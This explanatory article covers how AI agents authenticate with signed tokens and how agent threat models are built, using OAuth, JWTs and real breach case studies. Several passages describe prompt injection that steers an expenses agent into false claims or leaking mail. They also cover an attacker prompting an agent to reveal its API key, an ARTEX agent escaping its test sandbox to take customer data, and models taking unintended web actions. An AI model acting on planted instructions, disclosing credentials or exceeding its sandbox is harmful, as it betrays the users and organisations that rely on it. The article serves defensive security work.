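# Identity and authentication for AI agents holding signed credentials

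## How software proves who it is with signed tokens

Identity and authentication for AI agents is the area of computer security concerned with how an AI agent shows other software who it is and what it may do. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and tools carry it out, with limited human supervision. Agents read mail, place orders and change records, and for this they use the same signed credentials as people and ordinary software. A signed credential is a statement about who someone or something is, or what it may do, with a digital signature to protect it. Most of the credentials in question are tokens, meaning signed credentials, usually short-lived, that software presents to a service to gain access. (Language models also process text in units called tokens. The two share only the name.)

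Little of this technology is new. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, wants organisations to apply identification and authorization controls to agents, and in a later post it says many of the difficulties have troubled identity management for decades. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a whitepaper from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, describes the resources already available for today's agents and sets out an agenda for the problems that more autonomous ones will raise. Scale is one such problem. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity program, expects organisations to go from a small set of non-human identities to a very large number.

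### Ana and the expenses agent

Ana, an employee back from a business trip, asks her company's expenses agent to file an expense claim. The agent searches her mailbox for receipts, requests a missing hotel invoice from a supplier's booking agent, and submits the claim to the company's finance service. The mail service must check that Ana allowed the search. The supplier has no account for Ana, so it depends on her employer to vouch for her. The finance service must check whose claim it is and whether this agent may file it.

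OAuth, the framework most token systems now follow, has a server issue an application a separate credential with its own limits, so Ana doesn't have to give the agent her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), which defines OAuth, lists the problems with giving applications a password. The application has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gains far more access than it needs, with no time limit. Ana can shut out one application only by changing the password, which shuts out all the others too. A break-in at any of them exposes everything the password protects.

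*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent that receives this credential as a workload (a running piece of software) that calls a language model in a loop. The paper is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most internet standards, and an IETF working group on workload identity has since adopted it. In Ana's case, the surrounding program sends the model her request and a description of the available tools. The model returns a proposed action, such as a mailbox search for hotel receipts. The program carries out the action and passes the result back to the model, and the loop repeats until the job is done.

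The program holds the credentials. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model access to them, because an attacker could get the model to disclose them by planting instructions in text it reads (prompt injection). The finance service therefore checks the program's identity. This can establish which software sent a request, but not why the model proposed it.

### What a digital signature does

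A digital signature depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The issuer, the identity provider or authorization server that authenticates parties and signs their tokens, keeps one key private and publishes the other. To sign a token, the issuer runs the token's text and the private key, also called the signing key, through an algorithm that produces a short string, the signature. Anyone with the public key can then test whether the signature fits the text. The test fails if even one character of the text has changed, and nobody can feasibly produce a fitting signature without the private key.

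*JSON Web Signature (JWS)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015), the signing standard that most tokens use, also allows message authentication codes. The same shared secret is used to make and check these codes, so any service able to check a token could also forge one. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a public draft from NIST also known as IR 8587, generally advises against shared secrets for tokens, but notes that if each pair of issuer and service has its own secret, a leaked secret endangers only that pair.

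### Inside a token

*JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defines the most common token format. A signed JWT is a string of three parts (header, claims and signature) separated by periods. Each part is encoded in base64url, which turns arbitrary data into characters safe for web addresses. Anyone who obtains the string can decode it and read the contents, unless the issuer has also encrypted them.

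A decoded token for Ana's agent to use at the finance service might look like this, with the signature left out:

```
Header:
{ "typ": "at+jwt", "alg": "RS256", "kid": "key-2026-12" }

Claims:
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com/",
  "sub": "5ba552d67",
  "client_id": "expenses-agent",
  "aud": "https://finance.example.com/",
  "scope": "expenses.submit",
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796116500,
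  "auth_time": 1796114400,
  "jti": "c81f40e2a7"
}
```

The header holds what a service needs to process the token: its type (here an access token), the signature algorithm (RS256, which combines RSA signatures with the SHA-256 hash function), and an identifier for the key, since an issuer may use several. Each entry in the second part is called a claim, meaning an assertion about the subject.

| Claim | Meaning in Ana's token |
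|---|---|
| iss | The issuer, here the company's login service |
| sub | The subject: Ana, under an identifier unique at this issuer |
| client_id | The program that requested the token: the expenses agent |
| aud | The audience, the service for which the issuer meant the token |
| scope | What the token permits: submitting expense claims |
| iat | Time of issue, 09:00 UTC on 1 December 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
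| exp | Expiry, 09:15; from then on the service must refuse the token |
| auth_time | 08:40, when Ana last logged in |
| jti | A unique identifier for this token, which helps a service detect reuse |

Jones and colleagues make all their registered claims optional, so a correct JWT can lack an audience or an expiry time. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, requires seven claims, which are all those in the table except the scope and the login time. An issuer should still include the scope whenever the program's request named one. Galluzzo and Regenscheid also want the login time in every token. An issuer can add a "not before" claim (nbf) to delay when a token starts working.

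The two most important identities here are in the "sub" and "client_id" claims. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent in "client_id" and the person it acts for in "sub", and require the receiving service to consider both. Ana's identifier is deliberately meaningless. Bertocci points out that an issuer can also give her a different identifier at each service, so that two services cannot combine their records to track her.

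The issuer signs the encoded header and claims together. If a thief changed the expiry time or replaced the audience with another service, the signature would no longer match the token.

### From request to access

Hardt's framework offers several ways to get a token. When a person is involved, the usual one is the authorization code grant, which works as follows for Ana.

1. The agent's program sends Ana's browser to the issuer with a request that names the agent, the finance service and the scope it wants.
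2. The issuer authenticates Ana, ideally with a passkey or another method that resists phishing, and asks her to approve the request. It then sends her browser back to the agent with an authorization code. The program takes this code to the issuer and authenticates itself with its own credential.
3. The issuer checks the code, builds the claims, signs the token and returns it to the program.
4. The program calls the finance service and attaches the token to the call.
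5. The finance service (the receiving service, in general terms) tests the signature with the issuer's public key. It confirms that the token comes from the issuer it expects, is meant for it and has not expired, and then decides whether to carry out the request.

The agent never receives Ana's passkey. To search her mailbox, it needs a second token whose audience is the mail service, because the mail service should refuse a token issued for the finance service.

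Authentication establishes who a party is. The issuer does this twice in step 2, once for Ana and once for the program. Authorization determines what that party may do. Ana and the issuer decide part of this when they approve the scope, and the finance service decides the rest in step 5. Galluzzo and Regenscheid advise services not to grant access solely because a token is valid, but also to consider the context in which it arrives. For example, the finance service might accept Ana's token as genuine and still reject a claim above her spending limit.

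In step 5 the finance service doesn't need to contact the issuer about this token, because everything it must check is in the token or in the issuer's published keys. This is the main advantage of signed tokens for busy services and for services in other organisations. The alternative is a central server that tracks every session and answers queries about it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that such a server can cut off access at once, whereas an issuer has only limited ways to revoke a signed token before it expires. As a middle course, OAuth also allows opaque tokens, which are reference strings that the receiving service asks the issuer to look up.

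### Identity, access and refresh tokens, and API keys

Ana's token above is an access token, made for one service. An identity token carries information about a login, such as when and how Ana authenticated (at 08:40, for example), and applications use it to sign her in. The program sends a refresh token only to the issuer, to get a new access token when the old one expires. If the supplier takes three hours to find the invoice, a refresh token saves Ana from approving the same request again. It is also more useful to a thief than a token that expires in fifteen minutes.

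Identity tokens and access tokens look so similar that services can mix them up. An issuer may sign both with the same key, in which case the signature check passes for either. Bertocci's profile therefore requires services to check the "typ" entry in the token's header and reject any token not marked as an access token, even if its signature is valid.

Many services still admit software that presents an API key, a long random string that the service creates and links to an account. The key contains no claims, so by itself it carries no audience, expiry time or record of the person behind a request. A thief can use a copied key until somebody notices. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agents because they convey no identity, usually last a long time and are hard for operators to replace.

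That complaint partly applies to signed tokens too. Most are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds a copy. Their advantage over an API key is that a copy allows fewer actions and works for less time. Sender-constrained tokens reduce the risk further because they work only with proof that the sender holds a particular private key.

### Federation

The supplier's booking agent belongs to another company, which has its own accounts and its own issuer. Federation means that one organisation accepts identities vouched for by another. In the simplest case, the supplier configures its service to accept tokens from the issuer at Ana's company. It records the issuer's identifier and fetches the public keys from a web address that the issuer maintains. It can then check a token about Ana without creating an account for her. The supplier may prefer tokens from its own issuer, in which case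 the agent trades one token for another. This is called token exchange.

The technical part is fairly small, but the supplier now relies on how carefully a different company authenticates its staff and guards its signing key. This is why Galluzzo and Regenscheid require a trust agreement behind every federation of US government systems. They defer to NIST's federation guideline for the detailed rules. Its current version is by Temoshok, Richer and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*.

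### How machines did this before agents

Programs logged in to other programs long before language models existed. A company that runs a payroll job every night typically gives it a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The job can then use OAuth's client credentials grant to authenticate to the issuer with its own credential and receive an access token, without a user taking part. Hardt intends this grant for programs that act on their own behalf or under a prior arrangement. The token's "sub" claim then identifies the program. Bertocci warns that if programs may choose their own identifiers, a malicious one could pick the identifier of a powerful user, and a careless service would treat it as that user.

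Mutual TLS is another long-established method. TLS is the protocol that secures web connections, and normally only the server presents a certificate, a signed credential that ties its name to a public key. In mutual TLS, the calling program also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. Kasselman and colleagues regard this as strong authentication, but they note that many networks place proxies or load balancers between the two programs. These end one TLS connection and start another, so the caller's proven identity may not reach the server.

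Both methods carry over to agents. For an agent that acts on its own behalf, Kasselman and colleagues recommend the client credentials grant, with short-lived credentials from a system such as SPIFFE, a standard for workload identity, instead of a stored password. A program cannot stop to log in again as a person can, so Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest that services check other signs, such as whether a request fits the caller's expected behaviour. That is easy to define for the payroll job, which makes the same few calls every night, because its owner can list them beforehand. But Galluzzo told Fierce Network that agents operate "in a more probabilistic way than most previous software automation". This weakens the older safeguard, because expected behaviour is probably much harder to define for an agent whose model picks a new sequence of calls for every task.

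### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature on Ana's token shows the finance service that someone with the issuer's signing key signed this text and that nobody has altered it since. It proves that the company's issuer issued the token only if nobody else holds the key. Jones and colleagues make this a condition of trusting a JWT. The condition failed in an attack that Galluzzo and Regenscheid recount, in which foreign actors signed their own tokens with a stolen key and email servers accepted them. The token's claims can also be false even when the signature is valid, for example if the issuer logged in an impostor as Ana.

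The signature also does not identify the sender. Suppose the agent's program writes its requests, including the tokens, to a log file, and an intruder reads the file at 09:05. If Ana's token is a bearer token, the intruder can submit expense claims in her name for the next ten minutes, and the finance service will accept the token as valid.

The signature also doesn't cover the purpose of a request. Ana's token permits the agent to submit expense claims but doesn't specify the trip, the hotel or the amount. An email in her mailbox might contain hidden instructions that lead the model to propose a claim for a hotel stay that never happened. The program would then send that claim to the finance service with the token it already holds. The issuer signed the token, the agent is its rightful holder, and its scope includes submitting claims.

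## Drawing up a threat model for an agent that holds tokens

A threat model is a written account of who might misuse a system, how they could do it, and what would stop or detect them. Most of the threats to Ana's expenses agent existed before AI agents, because any software that relies on signed tokens faces them. Galluzzo and Regenscheid group these older threats into four classes. Other threats come from the agent itself, such as the claim for an invented hotel stay, which the real agent sent with a genuine token.

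### Four classes of threat to signed tokens

| Threat | What the attacker does | Example at Ana's company | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture or modification | Writes a false token or alters a real one | Gives a token for Ana's agent a wider scope | Test every signature; protect the signing key |
| Redirect | Uses a token where the issuer did not intend it to work | Receives the agent's token at the supplier and sends it on to the finance service | Name an audience in every token and check it; limit each signing key to one environment |
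| Replay | Presents the same token to the same service again | Submits Ana's claim a second time with a copied token | Give each token a unique identifier and check for reuse |
| Signing key compromise | Copies the issuer's private key | Signs tokens for Ana, her manager and everyone else | Isolate the key, for example in hardware; replace it regularly |

Checks of context, such as the caller's device or location, help against all four.

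The classes overlap; forgery, for example, usually depends on a stolen signing key. Replay here means only repeated use of a token at the same service. Checking token identifiers stops it only where the service expects to see each token once. Ana's agent may need several calls to the finance service to file one claim, so its token has to work more than once, and a thief's copy would work too. A threat model for an agent therefore needs a separate entry for copied tokens. It also needs entries for malware, compromised devices and insiders, which Galluzzo and Regenscheid cover only in passing.

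### Forged assertions in the SolarWinds attack

SolarWinds supplied software to thousands of organisations, including US federal agencies. In an espionage campaign that became public in December 2020, intruders got in through that software and then forged assertions, which are signed statements about a login. The assertions were in SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), an older format than JWT. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe an attack that ran roughly as follows.

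1. The attackers delivered malware to SolarWinds customers through the company's supply chain.
2. Inside a customer's network, they took over administrator accounts with privileged access to Active Directory Federation Services, Microsoft software with which an organisation can run its own issuer.
3. This gave them the means to sign assertions as that issuer.
4. They wrote assertions for the users whose data they wanted and signed them.
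5. Email and other services found the signatures valid and let the attackers in.

Multifactor authentication didn't help the victims, because a receiving service receives only the issuer's signed statement that a login took place. If an intruder gained the same rights over the login service at Ana's company, they could sign a token for her expenses agent without involving Ana, her passkey or the agent.

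### A stolen signing key at Microsoft

The SolarWinds intruders had to break into each victim's own issuer, but Storm-0558, a hacking group with links to the Chinese government, needed only one key. The official US account, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), describes how the group read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary.

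Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. It planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed this because it had trouble strengthening its consumer key systems. By May 2023 the group had a copy of the key and was using it to sign its own tokens.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why a consumer key worked on government mail when it should not have. In 2018 the company began to publish its consumer and enterprise public keys at a common address, so that applications could serve both kinds of customer. Services that fetched keys from there had to check a token's signature and also which kind of account the key was for. Microsoft's software library checked the signature but left the second check to developers. The mail system's developers, who switched to the common address in 2022, assumed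 that the library did both checks, so their system accepted a token for an enterprise mailbox that was signed with a consumer key.

This intrusion combined three of the four classes. The attackers held a stolen signing key, manufactured tokens with it, and used them in an environment the key was never meant for. They kept access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Board, or over 60,000, according to Galluzzo and Regenscheid.

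The State Department noticed unusual access to its mail on 15 June 2023. The next day, it received several alerts from a rule its security staff had written. The rule analysed a log of access to individual mailboxes, which Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. It had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated. According to Cyber Safety Review Board interviews, Microsoft at first suspected ordinary stolen credentials or compromised devices. It found the forged tokens on 26 June, ten days after the State Department had contacted it. Its staff then worked through 46 hypotheses, including that the attackers had broken the cryptography with a quantum computer.

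How the group got the key remains unknown. Microsoft first suggested that a crashed system had left the key in a snapshot of its memory, which staff then moved to a less protected network. In March 2024 the company said it had found no snapshot containing the key. It still thinks operational errors exposed the key.

Galluzzo told Fierce Network that a compromised signing key makes attacks much harder to detect and deal with because the false tokens look legitimate. In many real cases, according to Galluzzo and Regenscheid, only analysis of account activity and logs revealed the problem. Agents may weaken this last safeguard. An expenses agent that opens hundreds of messages to find receipts could easily trigger a rule like the State Department's, and security staff who see these alerts every day will probably stop investigating them.

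### Tokens taken from the Drift chat agent

An attacker who can copy tokens doesn't need to forge them. Drift is an AI agent that chats with visitors to companies' websites. Its owner, the sales software firm Salesloft, stored OAuth tokens that let Drift work with customer records in Salesforce, a widely used business database. One supplier therefore held working credentials for the data of hundreds of other companies.

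According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the thieves had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, between March and June 2025. They then moved into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's finding that, from 8 August to at least 18 August, the thieves exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems and searched it for passwords, cloud access keys and more tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Google confirmed that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

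Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a detailed account from the victim's side. On 12 August an intruder logged in to its Salesforce system with the Salesloft connection's credential. Over the following days the intruder counted records, studied how the support team handled cases and looked up the limits on automated requests. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of the company's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare learned of the breach on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. Its staff found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

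The proper issuer had issued these tokens for the proper application and service, so they would have passed checks of origin, audience and expiry. Short lifetimes alone would not have prevented the theft either. Ana's token is valid for fifteen minutes, at least four times as long as the final export took, and the thieves also had refresh tokens.

The attackers stole the chat agent's tokens from where they were stored, and they could have done the same to any other software with as many connections. The agent's language model seems to have had no role in the breach.

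### Breaches in 2026

Several thefts in 2026 resembled the one at Salesloft. ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* describes one involving Klue, another application with access to Salesforce. The companies affected included the security firm Tanium, and the thieves took mostly commercial information such as contact lists, quotes and emails.

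Vercel (2026), which hosts websites for developers, traced an April breach to Context.ai, an AI tool that one of its employees used. In a security bulletin quoted by The Hacker News (2026), Context.ai wrote that the attacker appeared to have used a compromised OAuth token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. The attacker took over the employee's Workspace account, moved from there to the employee's Vercel account, and decrypted settings in which customers kept API keys and other secrets. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, so a company can be exposed through an agent it never bought and may not know about.

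The attack on Composio (2026) in May went through an agent. Developers use Composio to connect their agents to other applications, so it stores tokens for many users. The attacker tried large numbers of exploits generated by a language model until one gave them a foothold in an internal AI tool that monitored Composio's systems. They abused this tool to gain elevated access to the systems that repair faulty connections. They then registered malicious tool definitions and eventually could run any code in the environment where agents' tools operate. Composio counted 5,001 leaked GitHub connections and a few dozen others, in total about 0.3% of its active connections. The attacker probably also had access to a cache of 5,241 API keys. In its bulletin, Composio does not say whether planted text or an ordinary software flaw gave the attacker control of the monitoring tool.

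Thieves also want the keys that agents use to pay for language models. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers have been harvesting AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", or running models at someone else's expense. *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (Global Security Mag, 2026) covers an October attack on a console that manages developers' keys for several AI providers. Some users reported unauthorised charges of more than $1,000.

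METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suffered a much larger loss. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that an attacker found an agent's dashboard exposed on the internet and prompted the agent to reveal its API key. The attacker then used the key for about three weeks. METR estimated that the model credits were worth about $600,000. The rule from Kasselman and colleagues that the model must never have access to credentials is meant to prevent this kind of theft.

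Attackers also use AI agents. ARTEX is an open-source tool whose agents plan and carry out break-ins, originally for authorised security tests. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that Microsoft found attackers have used it since August to search GitHub for leaked secrets and break in with those that still worked. In one case, an agent went from searching to stealing data in five minutes, so the owner of a leaked key may not have hours to cancel it.

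### Assumptions that agents break

Designers of older systems could usually rely on a few assumptions about the software that held a credential. Most of these assumptions were never written into a standard, so a company can apply them to agents without noticing.

| Older assumption | Why it usually held | What can now go wrong for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| The client does only what its code says | Developers wrote and tested every call | The agent cannot find the hotel invoice, so the model proposes a claim with a guessed amount and the program submits it |
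| The holder of a secret does not read untrusted text | A payroll job reads only the company's own records | Anyone can email Ana. A message with hidden instructions leads the agent to send private mail to an outsider along with its invoice request |
| Callers are few and long-lived | An administrator could list the service accounts and review them | The company starts a new copy of the agent for each claim. At the end of the month hundreds are running, and nobody notices an extra one or a refresh token left over from Ana's last trip |
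| A person's pace limits the damage | Ana needs several minutes to fill in a claim | The agent gets stuck in a loop and files hundreds of claims before her token expires |
| Misuse implies theft | Alarms looked for intruders, such as a login from an unfamiliar device | A false claim comes from the usual program and address with Ana's own token. No alarm sounds, and the log names Ana |

These assumptions were never completely true. A web browser holds its user's logins while it displays pages written by strangers, and browser makers have spent decades defending against the resulting attacks. A payroll job with a bug can pay everyone twice. But the assumptions were accurate enough for designing most software that ran on a company's servers.

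The second row describes a confused deputy, a party with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using it on their behalf. Ana's agent is allowed to read her mail and contact the supplier. The sender of the malicious message has neither permission but benefits from both through the agent.

Losing the last assumption probably matters most to the people who monitor a system. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its own models had taken unintended actions on real websites, so an agent can act in unintended ways even when nobody has stolen its token or tricked it. In a similar case that came to light in November, a researcher was running security benchmarks with ARTEX when the agent escaped its isolated test environment and took customer data from an internal application at WorkOS, a developer platform. According to Help Net Security, WorkOS called the interaction unintended and was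 slow to detect it. ARTEX is built to break into systems, so the case is weaker evidence about office agents, but the researcher meant WorkOS no harm.

Normal use of an agent can also look like an attack. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* (2026) compares the breaches at Vercel and Composio and finds the same sequence in both: an intruder gets into an account through an OAuth grant, reads sensitive mail and files, and uses what they find to get into other systems. It adds that AI agents increasingly do this every day by design. Ana's agent, for example, searches her mailbox, finds a booking reference and uses it at the supplier. A detection rule based only on this sequence cannot distinguish her agent from an intruder.

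### Which threats are new in kind

One way to sort the threats is to imagine replacing the agent with an ordinary script that runs fixed code and holds the same tokens. If a threat would remain, agents have at most made it more frequent or faster.

By this test, most of the incidents above are kinds of attack that predate AI agents. The attackers in the SolarWinds and Storm-0558 cases didn't need an agent. Those who stole tokens from Salesloft could have taken the same ones from an ordinary contact form with the same access to Salesforce. Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to other services, classes the Context.ai breach as "token hoarding", in which one service accumulates credentials for many customers. Companies did this before AI agents existed, but agents lead them to hold more credentials because an agent is more useful the more accounts it can reach. Arcade has a commercial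 interest in this diagnosis, but the breaches at Salesloft and Composio support it.

The growth in number is still serious. Biometric Update reports that Google's investigators saw one attacker use AI agents to plan, build and run a campaign that compromised thousands of credentials in less than six hours. They also found a server holding more than 23,800 secrets, including API keys for cloud and AI services. The average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled in 2026. Defences against these thefts already exist, but companies have to apply them to many more credentials and react much faster.

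Three threats would largely disappear if a script took the agent's place:

- **Instructions in data.** A stranger's text changes what the rightful holder of a token does with it.
- **Secrets on request.** Someone asks the agent for its credential in plain words and gets it, as at METR.
- **Unprompted misuse.** The model chooses a harmful action on its own while it works on a legitimate task.

These problems are old too, but they are harder to fix in an agent. The term "confused deputy" dates from the 1980s, and attackers have long entered commands into web forms run by programs that passed them to a database unchecked. A developer can fix such a program by finding the faulty line, correcting it and testing the result. An agent that acts on a malicious email has no faulty line to correct, because the company installed it to read text and choose actions based on it. Accidental errors are also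 harder to correct, because a model may handle ninety-nine claims well and invent a receipt for the hundredth, whereas a buggy payroll job makes the same mistake each time until someone repairs it.

Better protection for keys and tokens helps against theft and forgery, whoever commits them, but does little against an agent that misuses a token it rightfully holds. To defend against that misuse, the company has to limit what the token permits and what the program will carry out, and the finance service has to judge the claim itself. The threat of secrets on request is the easiest of the new threats to remove, because keeping the key out of the model's reach prevents the loss that METR suffered.

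### Ana's credentials one by one

A practical way to write the threat model is to list every credential the agent's work depends on and, for each one, consider what happens if someone else gets a copy and what happens if the agent itself misuses it.

| Credential | If someone copies it | If the agent misuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer's signing key | Can sign tokens for any employee, at any service that trusts the issuer | Not possible, as the agent never holds it |
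| The program's own credential | Can pose as the expenses agent to the issuer | Requests tokens for tasks that nobody gave it |
| Refresh token | Can get new access tokens, if the thief also has the program's credential | Keeps its access after the claim is finished |
| Mailbox token | Can read Ana's mail, including login links and password resets | Passes private messages to the supplier |
| Finance token | Can file claims in Ana's name until the token expires | Files a false or duplicate claim |
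| Supplier token | Can obtain invoices and travel details | Requests another traveller's invoice |
| API key for the language model | Can run models at the company's expense | Runs up a large bill in a loop |

A compromised signing key would do the most damage, but whoever runs the login service is responsible for protecting it, because the whole company depends on it even without agents. Among the credentials that exist because of the agent, the mailbox token deserves more attention than its scope suggests. Many services let people log in through a link sent by email. At Composio, the attacker used employees' compromised Gmail tokens to enter other internal systems this way. Anyone who can read Ana's mail may therefore be able to log in as her wherever an emailed link is enough.

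The list also needs to include people who can put text in front of the model. For the expenses agent, that means anyone who can email Ana, influence the supplier's replies, or write a document that the agent opens. None of them needs an account at the company. An attacker who would struggle to steal the finance token may find it easy to email Ana.

Finally, each row needs the name of someone who can cancel the credential and knows how to do it. Cloudflare learned of the Drift theft three days after Salesloft had revoked the tokens. Composio warned its customers that deleting a connection in its product doesn't necessarily cancel the token at the other service, and that Composio could not revoke some connections at all. If Ana removes the expenses agent from her settings, it may still have access to her mailbox.

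## Giving an agent an identity of its own

The quickest way to let an agent into Ana's mail and the finance service is to give it her password or copy the session cookie her browser received when she logged in. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, people now commonly share personal and work credentials with agents. This works immediately because every service already accepts Ana's credentials. A copied session cookie even bypasses her passkey, because the service won't require it again until the session ends.

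The drawback appears in the finance service's log. Suppose Ana files a claim by hand at 09:04, and the agent, logged in as Ana, files another at 09:07:

```
09:04  user=ana  action=submit_claim  amount=38.50
09:07  user=ana  action=submit_claim  amount=412.00
```

If the second claim is for a hotel stay that never happened, no one can tell from the log whether Ana or the agent invented it. Ana can truthfully deny filing it, but a dishonest employee could make the same denial. Security specialists use the term non-repudiation for evidence that prevents such denials, and NIST notes that financial transactions and health records particularly depend on it. The finance service also can't set a lower limit for agents, because it can't detect when an agent is filing a claim.

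With an identity for the agent, the second entry could look like this:

```
09:07  agent=expenses-agent  for=ana  action=submit_claim  amount=412.00
```

The "for=ana" part depends on how the token records delegation. The "agent" part needs a name for the agent and a way for the agent to prove that the name is its own.

Even if a company properly gives an agent its own identity, the agent can end up using the user's identity partway through a task. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has a feature called elicitation for requesting more information from the user. NIST warns that this feature could be used to request a password, which the agent could then use to log in as the user. Under the protocol, developers are not supposed to request sensitive information this way, but Ana may not know that.

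### What the identity names

"The expenses agent" could mean the language model, the program around it, one running copy of that program, a copy's work on a single expense claim, or the company that operates it all. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that a recent IETF meeting discussed a related confusion in OAuth, whose client identifiers don't always distinguish a piece of software from one instance of it. The distinction rarely mattered for a web application, but it matters more when the company starts a new copy of the agent for each claim and changes the model every few months.

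| The identity names | When the company updates the model | When a hundred copies run at once |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The name changes, and services must update their access rules | All copies share a name with every other agent that uses the model |
| The program | The name stays, so services may not notice the change | The log cannot show which copy filed a false claim |
| The running instance | New copies get new names | The company can stop one copy, but cannot list the names in advance |
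| The task | The next claim gets a new name anyway | There are a hundred names, and most disappear within the hour |
| The operator | The name stays | The expenses agent looks the same as the company's other agents |

The model is usually a poor basis for an agent's identity, because thousands of companies may rent the same one. Ana's agent and the supplier's booking agent could have the same name. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from an industry group, gives an exception, a fraud-detection model that several customers share.

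Naming the program is the most familiar option, but the name can stay the same when the model changes. The Coalition for Secure AI lists as a threat the case where an attacker replaces the approved model and the agent keeps its credentials. An ordinary update can cause the same problem. If the company switches models, the finance service still receives the same name and may keep spending limits that someone chose after testing the old model. The Coalition therefore recommends attaching the code and model versions to the identity as claims, so that a service can require a version the company has tested.

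Giving each instance its own identity produces the clearest log and lets security staff stop a single faulty copy. The names can share a prefix, as in `expenses-agent/7f3a` and `expenses-agent/91c0`, so that one access rule can cover every name starting with `expenses-agent` while the log keeps the full name.

Opinions differ on how long an agent's identity should last. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or depend on the task. The Coalition's paper recommends a short-lived identity in one place and a persistent one in another. *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), from the digital credential software company SpruceID, is clearer. It recommends keeping the identity for a long time and granting permissions only for a task or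 session. If an agent got a new identity for each claim, nobody could easily see that the same agent had filed nine false claims in a month.

Ana's company could reasonably give the program a stable name, list the versions as claims, record an instance identifier in the log and put the task in the access token. Outsiders need less of this information. Flanagan points out that a service may want to identify an agent to settle liability, keep out attackers or serve it better, and that each purpose calls for different information. If the expenses agent starts a subagent to request the hotel invoice, the company should record which subagent it was. The supplier probably only needs to know that the request comes from an authorised agent of Ana's company.

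### Ways to prove the identity

The simplest way to give an agent its own identity is a service account with an API key. The Coalition for Secure AI still accepts narrow service accounts and keys for low-risk agents, such as one that answers common questions, but wants companies to move to short-lived credentials over time.

The company can go one step further and register the agent with the issuer as an OAuth client. The issuer gives the agent a client identifier and records how it will authenticate. Registering by hand is slow if agents are often added and removed, so Kasselman and colleagues also allow automatic registration, or a web address as the identifier. The issuer can fetch the agent's details from that address without any earlier arrangement.

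SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives workloads names such as `spiffe://example.com/expenses-agent`. Here, `example.com` is the trust domain, the organisation or environment that controls the names, and `expenses-agent` identifies the workload. The accompanying credential is an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), which can be a certificate with a matching private key or a JWT that works as a bearer token. SPIRE is software that issues these credentials.

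The IETF's WIMSE group (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is writing standards for workloads that call each other across different systems. A SPIFFE name also counts as a WIMSE name. WIMSE's Workload Identity Token contains the agent's name and public key. With each request, the agent can send a second, short-lived token that it signs with its private key. This proof token names the receiving service and includes a hash of the identity token, so a thief who copies only the identity token can't use it. Unlike the identity in mutual TLS, the proof can pass through proxies. Because the proof isn't tied to the connection, the receiving service has to check that the proof names it and reject reused proofs.

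Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) don't depend on a single issuing authority. An identifier such as `did:example:1234abcd` leads to a document with the agent's public keys. A DID alone shows only that the agent controls a key, so the agent also carries verifiable credentials, which are statements signed by others. For example, Ana's company might sign a statement that this agent may request invoices. As in federation, the supplier still has to decide whether to trust the company.

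| Option | Proof offered | Lifetime | Effort | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service account with API key | The sender has a copy of the key | Until someone replaces it | Very low | Prototypes and low-risk older services |
| Registered OAuth client | The sender has the credential on record at the issuer | The registration can last years, its tokens minutes | Moderate | Agents that act for people at services with OAuth |
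| SPIFFE with SPIRE | The program passed checks of its machine and software | One hour by default for certificates | High at first, then low for each new agent | Agents on the company's own servers or in its cloud |
| WIMSE | The sender holds the private key for a workload's name | Short | High while the standards are unfinished | Calls through proxies or across several systems |
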